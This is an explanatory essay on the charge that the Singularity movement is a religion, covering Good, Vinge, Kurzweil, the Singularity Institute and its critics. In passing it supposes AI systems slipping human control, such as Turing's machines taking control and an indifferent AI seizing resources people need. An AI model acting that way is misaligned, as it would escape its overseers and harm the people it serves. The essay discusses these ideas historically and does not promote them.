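# Is the Singularity Movement a Religion? The Charge, the Evidence, and the Dispute Between Theorists and Engineers

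## What is the Singularity movement, and what was the Singularity Institute?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Most people who expect it think it would follow the creation of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The Singularity movement is a loose network of people who expect the event and think someone should act now to bring it about safely. It grew up on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. From 2000 its best-known organisation was the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

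Critics have called the movement a religion since the 1990s, but its members never shared a single doctrine. The three writers they cite most often, I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, made different arguments.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea that machines might overtake people is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments. The argument that later writers built on came from Good, a British mathematician.

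Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

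The intelligence explosion takes up only a few lines of Good's paper. Most of the rest is about how networks of neurons store meaning, because Good expected the machine to run on artificial neural circuitry and to learn from reward and correction, as a child does. He speculated openly and offered no blueprint. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". It might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

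Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, established "the Singularity" as the name of the event. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his non-fiction, gives a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first published piece on the subject. Ten years later he set out the full case at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected intelligence greater than human within thirty years, because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen: a computer "wakes up", a large network does so together with its users, people join with computers so closely that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists improve the human brain.

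Vinge then argued, much as Good had, that a greater intelligence would speed up progress, including progress in making still greater intelligences. He added an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining different possibilities. Minds that could run such simulations even faster would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded", and people living beforehand can say little about what would follow.

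Vinge thought laws could not prevent the Singularity because each advance in automation gave too great a competitive advantage, and he considered human extinction a possible result. He also said he could be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. In that case, the machines of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress could level off before the Singularity occurred.

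Kurzweil, an American inventor, argued from trends. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and his law runs roughly as follows:

- An evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to build the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially.
- As the process becomes more cost-effective it attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows.
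- Any one method eventually exhausts its potential, and a new method then takes over and keeps the growth going.

His main evidence was a graph of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He predicted that Moore's Law, the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. He did not expect computing to slow down as a result, because integrated circuits were already the fifth technology to continue the trend.

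Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that the twenty-first century will see about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This assumes that the rate of progress keeps doubling every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, it holds 20 years of progress, the next holds 40, and the tenth holds 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has predicted AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045, as people merge with their machines. He uses the word "Singularity" only for the later date.

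### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 these arguments had become mixed together in popular discussion. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, tried to separate them, naming them Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The glossary of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, assigns them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively.

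| Idea | Core claim | Main proponent | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology improves along smooth exponential curves, so people can forecast it | Kurzweil | The curves flatten and no new method revives them |
| Event horizon | Once minds greater than human exist, people today cannot predict what follows | Vinge | People make reliable predictions about minds much smarter than their own |
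| Intelligence explosion | A machine that can design better machines sets off a runaway process | Good | Each improvement makes the next one harder by more than it helps |

The claims are hard to reconcile. Kurzweil forecasts decades ahead, including the period after superhuman machines arrive, which Vinge thought nobody could predict. Kurzweil knew of the disagreement and wrote that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction" to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity. Good's argument does not depend on a growth curve or a date. Showing that computer hardware had stopped improving would damage Kurzweil's forecast and Vinge's timetable, but it would not settle what a machine could do with its own design.

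Simple mathematics distinguishes smooth acceleration from a runaway. Let x be the power of a technology. If x grows in proportion to its present level (dx/dt = kx), the curve is exponential and becomes very steep, but x is finite at every date. If each gain also raises the return on further effort, so that dx/dt = kx^(1+a) with a greater than zero, x goes to infinity at a definite time, 1/(a·k·x₀^a), where x₀ is the starting level. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. No real technology becomes infinite, so the model presumably fails before that date.

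Kurzweil stated that his growth rates "remain finite" and that the break in history is a matter of human perspective. Good gave no growth equation for his intelligence explosion, but others have tried to supply one. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews these attempts, which range from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth. It reports that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the economic growth models.

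Few people hold only one of the three ideas. Vinge combined an intelligence explosion with an event horizon and based his dates on a hardware trend. People also still use the word "singularity" more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". He described it as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's meaning than to Good's.

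### From "believer" to "activist"

Most of the early enthusiasts came from transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Many hoped for mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind from brain to computer. One branch of transhumanism, the Extropians, had its own institute under the philosopher Max More. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) presented transhumanism as an extension of humanism. He wrote that transhumanists shared the humanist preference for reason over "external religious authority" and added science and technology as a means of pushing past human limits.

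The Extropians also ran a mailing list, where much of the early argument about the Singularity took place. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, who thought such conversations ranged too widely to examine anything properly, organised a more disciplined one. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists the 34 people he invited to comment, among them Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Yudkowsky. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and a fortnight of open debate on the mailing list followed.

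An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000), a self-taught AI theorist who was then twenty, redefined the word to mean someone who thinks the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". Thinking the event probable was no longer enough. Kurzweil later used the label for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, so a "Singularitarian" in print may be a believer, an activist or a thoughtful reader of Kurzweil.

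Yudkowsky was already wary of religious readings. His definition required the Singularity to be a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He counted an event as technology if a person caused it by pressing a button, and as magic if a person caused it by chanting a spell. He was willing to work with people who thought the Singularity would trigger Armageddon, provided they described the two events in separate terms and kept their religion out of the engineering. He was cautious because he expected "a lot of loonies" to attach themselves to the idea if it became public.

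He also wrote that the principles "surely are not articles of faith", that people could reject most of them and still be Singularitarians, and that neither he nor Vinge nor the Institute had authority over anyone else. Another of his defining principles was that a Singularitarian must not want a private Singularity and must be willing to share whatever fate she expects for humanity.

In a section of the same document titled "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky described the best outcome as endless growth for every human being, life without end, and a permanent stop to cruelty, poverty and death. He acknowledged that this might be unattainable and said that his hope "can never be a promise".

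### The Singularity Institute

On 1 January 2000, the date on the *Principles*, Yudkowsky also released a long strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). It proposed starting an AI industry through open-source development and founding an institution for the purpose. His announcement of the plan, *SITE* (2000), gave 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon".

The plan was to create superintelligence as soon as possible. Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to lead to a short worldwide war, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first because, unlike a weapon, it could have a conscience. He also considered the people who would die during any delay, about 150,000 a day. He later recalled in the *Principles* that he had been sure a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical.

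Brian and Sabine Atkins co-founded the Institute in July 2000 and were among its early backers. Within a year Yudkowsky had lost his confidence about ethics. The April 2001 revision of the *Principles* still recommends creating the Singularity as fast as possible, but concedes that "things have gotten a bit more complicated" with the invention of Friendly AI. Friendly AI was the Institute's early name for a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for humans. The need for such a design follows from doubting that intelligence brings kindness.

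Yudkowsky explained the new programme on his personal website. He argued that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original goals, so the goals of the first mind that can improve itself may settle the future of intelligence from Earth. He therefore proposed to work out a formal theory of how a mind could rewrite itself, including the part that does the rewriting. On the same page he declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes both the *Principles* and the plan, so quoting either as the Institute's settled creed means relying on work its author has disowned.

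The Singularity Institute later described its purpose in much more measured language. It said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and it aimed to find out how to make the result good rather than predict whether it would be. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, not just faster chips. It worried that an AI indifferent to people might use the scarce resources they need to survive for something else.

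A small number of wealthy sympathisers provided the money. Before the Institute existed, the announcement of a Singularitarian mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, joked that the movement was "oversupplied with brains relative to money" and would relax its standards for any interested millionaire. The Institute's best-known donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal.

From 2006 to 2012 the Institute held the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that brought its staff together with scientists, investors and journalists. Kurzweil helped start the Summit and sat on the Institute's board for several years. To outsiders he and Yudkowsky seemed to represent a single creed, although Yudkowsky spent part of that period explaining that his idea of the Singularity differed from Kurzweil's.

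The name caused further confusion after 2009, when Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in California. It was an unaccredited private institute funded by companies, and it taught executives and graduates about fast-improving technologies. The Singularity Institute sold it the Singularity Summit and the rights to the Singularity name at the end of 2012, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute early in 2013. The new name appears on Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book of their arguments over how sudden an intelligence explosion would be.

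Researchers also now speak less of Friendly AI than of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. The term applies to today's chatbots as well as to a future superintelligence, and many people who work on alignment have never called themselves Singularitarians.

Old associates from the Extropians list now disagree over what to do about AI. In January 2026 More, Yudkowsky, the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2009 survey of models, met online to debate its future. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who sides with the transhumanists, reports that More stressed the danger of going without advanced AI, which might prevent deaths from ageing. Yudkowsky, who had once set 2010 as the target date for the Singularity, argued for a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data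 centres in countries that refused to comply.

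## Who called the movement a religion, and what did they mean?

In the 1990s, science fiction writers were already portraying the Extropians as a religious group. In a message that Whitworth (1998) quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of three works of fiction that used the word "extropian". In two of them the Extropians were a cult, and in the third a cult member cited them to justify himself. A year later, Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon* included "Eutropians", who think technology has made humans into a new species that is immortal, omnipresent because of the internet and "headed towards omnipotence". Nielsen (1999) copied out the passage for other enthusiasts in *extropian and transhuman publicity*.

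### "The rapture of the nerds"

The best-known version of the joke goes back at least to 1998, when the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod published *The Cassini Division*. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi's review of the book, refers to the Singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that at the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

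MacLeod's joke mocked what Singularity enthusiasts wanted but left open whether they could have it. In his novel, the nerds turn out to be right and get their Rapture. Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, told fellow enthusiasts that "people like us are clearly the bad guys in the book".

The phrase "the rapture of the nerds" became more critical with use. By 2008 the novelist Charles Stross was crediting it to MacLeod and complaining that other writers had turned the Singularity into "magic pixie dust that could do anything", as Canavan (2008) recorded. Stross and Cory Doctorow used the phrase as the title of a comic novel in 2012. However, a participant in *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, thought MacLeod's version was partly ironic and "not straightforwardly negative". In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the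 novel, another reader wrote that MacLeod had used the words only "approximately".

### Lanier and the dogma of "cybernetic totalism"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, turned the joke into an argument. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, objected to a "resplendent dogma" among his own colleagues, which he called cybernetic totalism. He divided it into six beliefs:

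1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
4. Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's Law will make computing better in quality as well as quantity.
6. Computers will soon become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, meaning a doctrine about the end of the world. He attributed versions of it to Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. He did not mention the Singularity Institute, which was only a few months old.

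Lanier's evidence was the poor state of software. Around 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files. In 2000, the same job ran overnight on a far faster laptop. One reason he gave was that many algorithms need much more than twice the work when a problem doubles in size. He added that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and that large programs fill up with old code that later programmers have to work around. He saw no evidence that Moore's Law could overcome these problems without new ideas.

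Some of his colleagues hoped that programs would evolve intelligence on their own. He answered that, in every known example, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, quickly become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Kurzweil replied on the same website, Edge, in *One Half an Argument*. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a field's future by the difficulty of today's work. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so they doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. The work would take 10,000 years at a constant pace, but would end in the fourteenth year if the pace doubled annually. He also cited the internet, which had tens of thousands of nodes in the mid-1980s and doubled in size every year.

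These examples show how badly people judge steady doubling, but they do not answer Lanier. Biochemists in 1985 knew how to transcribe a genome and needed to do it faster, whereas nobody in 2000 knew how to write a program that could design its own successor, so there was no rate to double. Lanier's forecast also relied on a trend, since he assumed that software would progress over the next fifty years much as it had over the last fifty. Lanier's (2000) *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* asked whether Kurzweil's curves predicted anything or merely connected milestones that someone had picked to fit.

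Lanier objected to people who treat one useful metaphor as the only true one, and who treat technology as a force that nobody is responsible for. He did not object to faith as such. He thought deciding whether a computer deserves empathy is "ultimately a matter of faith", and he admitted his own refusal to grant it rested on his "particular faith".

The people he criticized engaged with his argument. Kurzweil reprinted *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* on his own website in July 2001 and linked to his reply. Sandberg (2000), an Extropian, agreed in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"* that there was "an awful amount of badly thought out fluff" about technological end times and admitted to having written some of it.

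### Carrico and the "robot cult"

Dale Carrico, an American teacher of rhetoric, attacked transhumanists in general on his blog, Amor Mundi. He was more interested in how they talked than in whether their forecasts were right. In *Still More on Superlativity*, Carrico (2007) used "superlative" for talk that credits technology with a will of its own and a "sublime significance". He thought such talk borrows religious images and serves religious needs, such as the wish for deeper meaning. He also associated it with groupthink, a craving for authority and contempt for the body.

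In the comments below the post, he wrote that one need not "join the robot cult" to criticise it. He compared Singularitarians who estimate the odds of superintelligence to monks who debate how many angels fit on the head of a pin. He argued that an outsider can judge the worth of the monks' debate even if the monks are brilliant and the debate has experts and factions.

Carrico, an atheist, did not object to religion in what he called its "modest social role". His main worry was political. He believed that dramatic talk about machines of the distant future encourages hype and fear, and makes people less able to make democratic decisions about existing technology.

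Nick Tarleton, a reader who considered himself a Singularitarian, gave the best reply. He accepted that dismissing whatever sounds religious is usually a good rule, but added that "reality is under no obligation to always conform to it". Whether a small group could build a very powerful AI is largely a technical question, and Tarleton complained that Carrico seemed to have answered it without examining it. Carrico responded that demands for technical debate always shift attention from the harm being done now to an imagined future.

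Carrico could be right about that harm even if the forecasts were accurate, so dismissing the forecasts required a separate argument. One of his supporters argued that Singularitarians had not convinced the wider intellectual world that their machines were plausible. That was a fair reason for doubt in 2007, but it would weaken if experts came to find the machines plausible.

### Horgan and IEEE Spectrum

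*IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, devoted a special issue to the Singularity in June 2008. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, attributed the "creed of the singularitarians" to the ancient wish to escape death. Zorpette mainly criticized Kurzweil's prediction that some people then alive would live indefinitely. He accused its supporters of misunderstanding neuroscience and of choosing dates early enough to save themselves.

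Zorpette based his verdict mostly on his readers' agreement: "Because we all know it's wrong." The contributors argued more carefully. The science journalist John Horgan said the forecasts underestimate the brain's complexity. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were confident that a machine would one day be conscious but doubted that uploading would arrive in time for anyone now alive. Zorpette also thought a conscious machine was "a matter of time", so he shared a central belief with the people he was mocking and disagreed with them about the date and immortality.

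Horgan went further two years later, after *The New York Times* ran a long article on Kurzweil. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, he wrote of the "Singularity cult" and called the Institute's 2008 Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful". The *Times* had implied that the idea deserved respect because accomplished people believed in it. Horgan replied that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

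Horgan drew his evidence from biology. Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the genome containing its design compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding more complexity. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it, and new treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease kept failing.

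This is a good reason to doubt that medicine will deliver immortality on Kurzweil's schedule. It is a much weaker objection to Good's intelligence explosion, which does not require anyone to cure a disease or copy a brain. Horgan also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts or repeated them to sell books, lectures and health supplements. That suspicion fits badly with the word "cult", at least for Kurzweil himself, because he would not be acting on faith if he did not believe his forecasts.

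Horgan debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people at the 2008 Summit. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), he recalled being the "token skeptic" there. He still used the word "cult", but wrote that he had once found the movement funny and that it now scared him.

### The New Atlantis at the 2009 Summit

Ari Schulman reported on the next Summit, held in New York, for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society. In his closing post (2009), he wrote that the movement's means might be scientific but its ends were "rather like those of a spiritual movement". He called Kurzweil its "de facto spiritual leader (and head coach)".

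Unlike most critics, Schulman had attended one of the movement's conferences, and described it in posts for The New Atlantis. People crowded around the famous speakers during the breaks and asked each other, "Have you seen Ray?" When a moderator suggested retraining scientists to work on AI, the audience broke into what Schulman called "rapturous applause". Kurzweil spoke last on the first day and ran twenty minutes over. Schulman compared him to a king who comes down after the play to give his judgment.

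Schulman also recorded a good deal that does not fit the picture of a religious gathering. A few people tried to start a standing ovation for Kurzweil, but nobody joined in. Most of the talks were dry and technical, and many attendees were frustrated that they could not question the speakers. Schulman criticised the organisers for running the event too much like a scientific conference when the audience wanted to discuss what their movement was for.

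Schulman did not use "spiritual" to mean "false" either. In a later post for The New Atlantis, he explained that he and his fellow bloggers disagreed about whether the Singularity would happen, but agreed that it was not inevitable and that choosing to bring it about would be a bad idea. *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), by a futurist blogger, recommended Schulman as a "useful counterpoint" to the movement's "gee whiz futurism".

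### What "religion" could mean

The critics used one label for at least five different claims, and a reader can accept any of them while rejecting the others.

One version of the charge is that the Singularity story resembles religious stories. An essayist in The Kenyon Review compared the machine's infinite intelligence to God's omniscience and its spread through the universe to God's omnipresence, and cast Kurzweil as the prophet. This charge often comes with the historical claim that the story descends from religion. Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* noted that Stross, for example, had pointed to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov as a forerunner of the Extropians.

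Zorpette claimed that people believe in the Singularity because they fear death. Erik Sofge's claim, in *Popular Science* in 2014, was about evidence rather than motive. He called the Singularity a "faith-based initiative", according to the futurist George Dvorsky's summary in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his published debate with Naam. Other writers described how people in the movement behaved. The profile *I, Robot* (2009) reported that Kurzweil gave 70 speeches a year at $30,000 each, to fans who "worship him as a kind of prophet".

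Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The story resembles religious stories | Close parallels that ordinary forecasts and political programmes lack | Equally close parallels in movements that nobody calls religious |
| The story descends from religious stories | Proof that early proponents took the idea from religious writers | Proof that they reached it independently, from work on computers |
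| Fear of death motivates belief | Believers predict dates that fall just within their own lifetimes | Dates bear no relation to age, or believers expect to lose by the event |
| People believe it without evidence | Believers keep their forecasts whatever happens | Believers name tests in advance and change their minds when the tests fail |
| Followers behave like a sect | They treat a leader as infallible and shun critics | They openly contradict their leaders and leave without penalty |

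The claim that the movement resembles a religion is the easiest to support, but it proves the least. In the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), another of Carrico's posts, a reader who signed as "Utilitarian" pointed out that critics could also compare environmentalism, socialism and the animal welfare movement to religion. Scholars of religion have since studied whether the movement descends from religion, and the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Selmer Bringsjord have questioned whether its beliefs rest on evidence.

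The same comments contain an early argument about the sect claim. One of Carrico's supporters quoted a definition of a cult as a group whose leader is "unchallengeable and considered infallible". "Utilitarian" replied that the movement had no single guru and that its prominent figures criticised one another's ideas. He conceded that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had some "excessively enthusiastic and uncritical fans".

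The supporter also remembered a mailing-list post from about 2004 in which a man close to the Institute blamed himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. The supporter said nobody on the list had found this outrageous, but he was relying on memory, and people may ignore a strange message for many reasons. Even so, "Utilitarian" agreed that the chance of an amateur building such a machine over a holiday was close to zero.

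### Does fear of death explain the belief?

Kurzweil is the strongest example. According to the *New York Times* article, which The Daily Grail's *Singularity Backlash* quoted at length, he plans to live for centuries and to bring dead people, including his father, back to life. He and the physician Terry Grossman had written *Transcend: Nine Steps to Living Well Forever* and founded a supplement company. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029, when he expects AI to match humans, and 97 in 2045, when he expects the Singularity, and he can hope to see both.

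Kurzweil plainly wants to escape death and bring back his father, but it is harder to tell whether that wish produced his forecast. Someone who had concluded from the history of computing that technology would soon defeat ageing would also take supplements and hope to see lost relatives again.

The explanation fits other people less well. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might make humanity redundant, and Vinge considered extinction a possible outcome, so neither offered much comfort. The young Yudkowsky did care about death, but most of the deaths he hoped to prevent were strangers'. He now wants to stop the technology he once hoped would prevent them. Zorpette himself acknowledged that some versions of the Singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff".

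A fair test would compare many forecasters' predictions with their ages. If fear of death shapes the predictions, older forecasters should name earlier years, and the dates should tend to fall shortly before each forecaster's own expected death. The test would also need a comparison group of experts with no interest in living forever. The critics of this period attempted nothing like this and relied on the example of Kurzweil.

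Believers can also make the same argument about their critics. One commenter at The Daily Grail suggested that critics had spent their lives learning to accept death and so found a shred of hope "simply too painful". He had no more evidence of their motives than they had of his. A strong wish for a conclusion is a good reason to check the argument for it carefully, but Kurzweil's graph of computing speeds is no more or less accurate because his father died.

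### How believers answered

Kurzweil usually answered his critics by citing his data. At the 2009 Summit he gave a talk about them and listed things computers now did that people had once said they never could. Schulman, in his post on the talk for The New Atlantis, thought this an important point but complained that Kurzweil was "picking really low-hanging fruit" and avoiding his best opponents. The commenter at The Daily Grail was more combative, saying that Kurzweil had "hundreds of pages of hard, objective data" and telling the critics to produce their own.

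The data rebut the crudest form of the charge, that Kurzweil believes in the Singularity with no evidence at all, but they don't show that the evidence is good enough. A long record of falling computing prices supports a forecast that prices will keep falling. Kurzweil needs further arguments, which price data can't provide, to conclude that cheaper computing will lead to a machine that can think and that such a machine could resurrect his father.

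Others attacked the comparison itself. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous Singularity Utopia (2011) was annoyed that the novelist William Gibson had called the Singularity a "Geek Rapture". The writer argued that critics were reasoning as if a car must be a cheetah because both are fast. This objection is sound against anyone who argues from resemblance alone, but it does not answer the claims about evidence or behaviour. The rest of the article probably did not help the cause. It promised that people would live forever and make any product at home for free, and that science would "supersede God's hypothetical supernatural powers". It also claimed that only "intellectual poverty" led anyone to compare these ideas with religion.

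By 2014 the argument was familiar enough that *The closing of the scientific mind*, an essay excerpted by Hot Air, simply stated that "the Kurzweil Cult teaches" a date for the Singularity. That year Sofge's article annoyed Dvorsky, who was convinced that machine superintelligence would come. He invited Ramez Naam, a novelist whom Sofge had described as a "Singularity skeptic", to debate it with him.

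Naam believed that people could in principle build machines smarter than themselves, but he thought it was much harder and further off than enthusiasts supposed. He also disliked the word "singularity" because the mathematical term implies infinity, and he argued that a machine twice as smart as a human could not make itself infinitely smart. He pointed to problems that become exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer with twice the power can handle only one more item.

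Naam also thought the word "Singularity" had an "aura of the quasi-religious" and encouraged "magical reasoning". People worried about their health, poverty or climate change could tell themselves that the Singularity would solve the problem. Dvorsky replied that nobody was predicting literal infinity, only a rapid rise to a very high level. But he agreed that the word had picked up too many meanings and that it was time to retire it. He suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" instead, though he was "still on the fence" about whether that explosion would be as sudden as some theorists expected.

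## Does its picture of the future come from religion, and would that make it false?

Scholars of religion began to study the Singularity closely in the 2000s. Some went further than novelists and journalists had, arguing that its picture of the future descends from Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world as well as resembling them. Resemblance and descent are two of the five claims critics make when they call the movement a religion. Resemblance alone does not prove descent, because people in different places can hope for the same thing without copying one another.

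### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Apocalypticism is the belief that God will soon destroy a corrupt world and replace it with a perfect one. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008), a professor of religious studies, listed three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI.

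*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) supported the comparison using passages from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

The comparison starts with how both groups divide the world. The ancient writers believed that evil forces were making good people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil, as Geraci reads them, instead divide the world into mind and body, and think the body limits the mind because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec considered the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death.

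The next parallel is the transformation of the world. The ancient writers expected God to end the suffering soon, by a plan he had already fixed. In the modern books, evolution brings the transformation, and Geraci stresses that the authors consider it inevitable. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci places in the same group, even suggested that the laws of physics may make supremely intelligent machines certain to arise.

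The order of events is similar too. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec expected intelligent machines to give people a life of "comfortable tribalism" before a "Mind Fire" of pure computation swept across the universe. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, see the "obvious influence" of the biblical sequence in this two-stage history.

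Finally, the saved receive new bodies. The ancient writers thought sin tainted human beings, who would need glorified, angelic bodies to live in God's kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil would upload human minds into robots and eventually do without the robots. In a virtual environment, Kurzweil wrote, "a virtual body will do just fine". Both also expected powerful computers to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. They regard a person as a pattern in a brain, so they think an accurate enough copy is as good as the original.

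The parallels are close, and Kurzweil did little to hide them. He called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote that people need a new religion. The parallel is weakest on bodies, since the apostle Paul expected the saved to keep theirs for ever. Geraci also notes exceptions within the group he describes, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

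A larger limitation is the choice of books. Geraci's thesis describes Kurzweil well but fits Good poorly, because the idea of an intelligence explosion includes no promise of a new body or resurrection.

Geraci's best evidence that the movement's picture of the future comes from religion is a comparison with Japan. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, finds spiritual power in rocks, trees and manufactured objects as well as in people. When Japanese factories first introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for the robots, and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them", though he said no one could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. According to Geraci, these traditions help explain why Japanese people welcome robots into public life, and show that a different religious background can produce a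 different story about machines.

This comes close to a test of the descent claim, but it covers only two cultures. Japan and the United States also differ in their industries, politics and popular fiction, any of which could affect how people imagine robots. Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the 2019 symposium, argued that Geraci's history is also too narrow because it leaves out race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson welcomed the criticism.

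Geraci did not conclude that the forecasts are wrong. He wanted people to notice the religious ideas because they influence public debate and funding for robotics, whether or not the forecasts are accurate.

### Amarasingam and the "new religious movement"

In 2008, Amarnath Amarasingam made a different comparison, arguing that futurology, his word for this kind of forecasting, belongs with the new religious movements that compete with older faiths. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, quotes his description of such movements and thinks transhumanism fits it. Some parts of the description fit much better than others.

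The movements he described serve the needs of their individual members. Kurzweil's advice on diet and supplements fits this description, but the Singularity Institute wanted to protect everybody, including people who had never heard of it. The movements he described also claim esoteric knowledge that has been lost, suppressed or newly discovered. Kurzweil did claim to have discovered a law of history, but most young sciences also claim new discoveries, and he published his data for anyone to examine.

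New religious movements offer an ecstatic or transfiguring experience more directly than older religions do, and a convert can have it at once. Uploading would certainly transfigure a person, but nobody has done it yet.

Amarasingam also wrote that the movements are loosely organised and have no systematic approach to the wider society. Singularity enthusiasts were loosely organised, and many knew one another only through mailing lists, but they did have plans for the wider society. Tirosh-Samuelson herself points out that enthusiasts for human enhancement held influential posts at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research.

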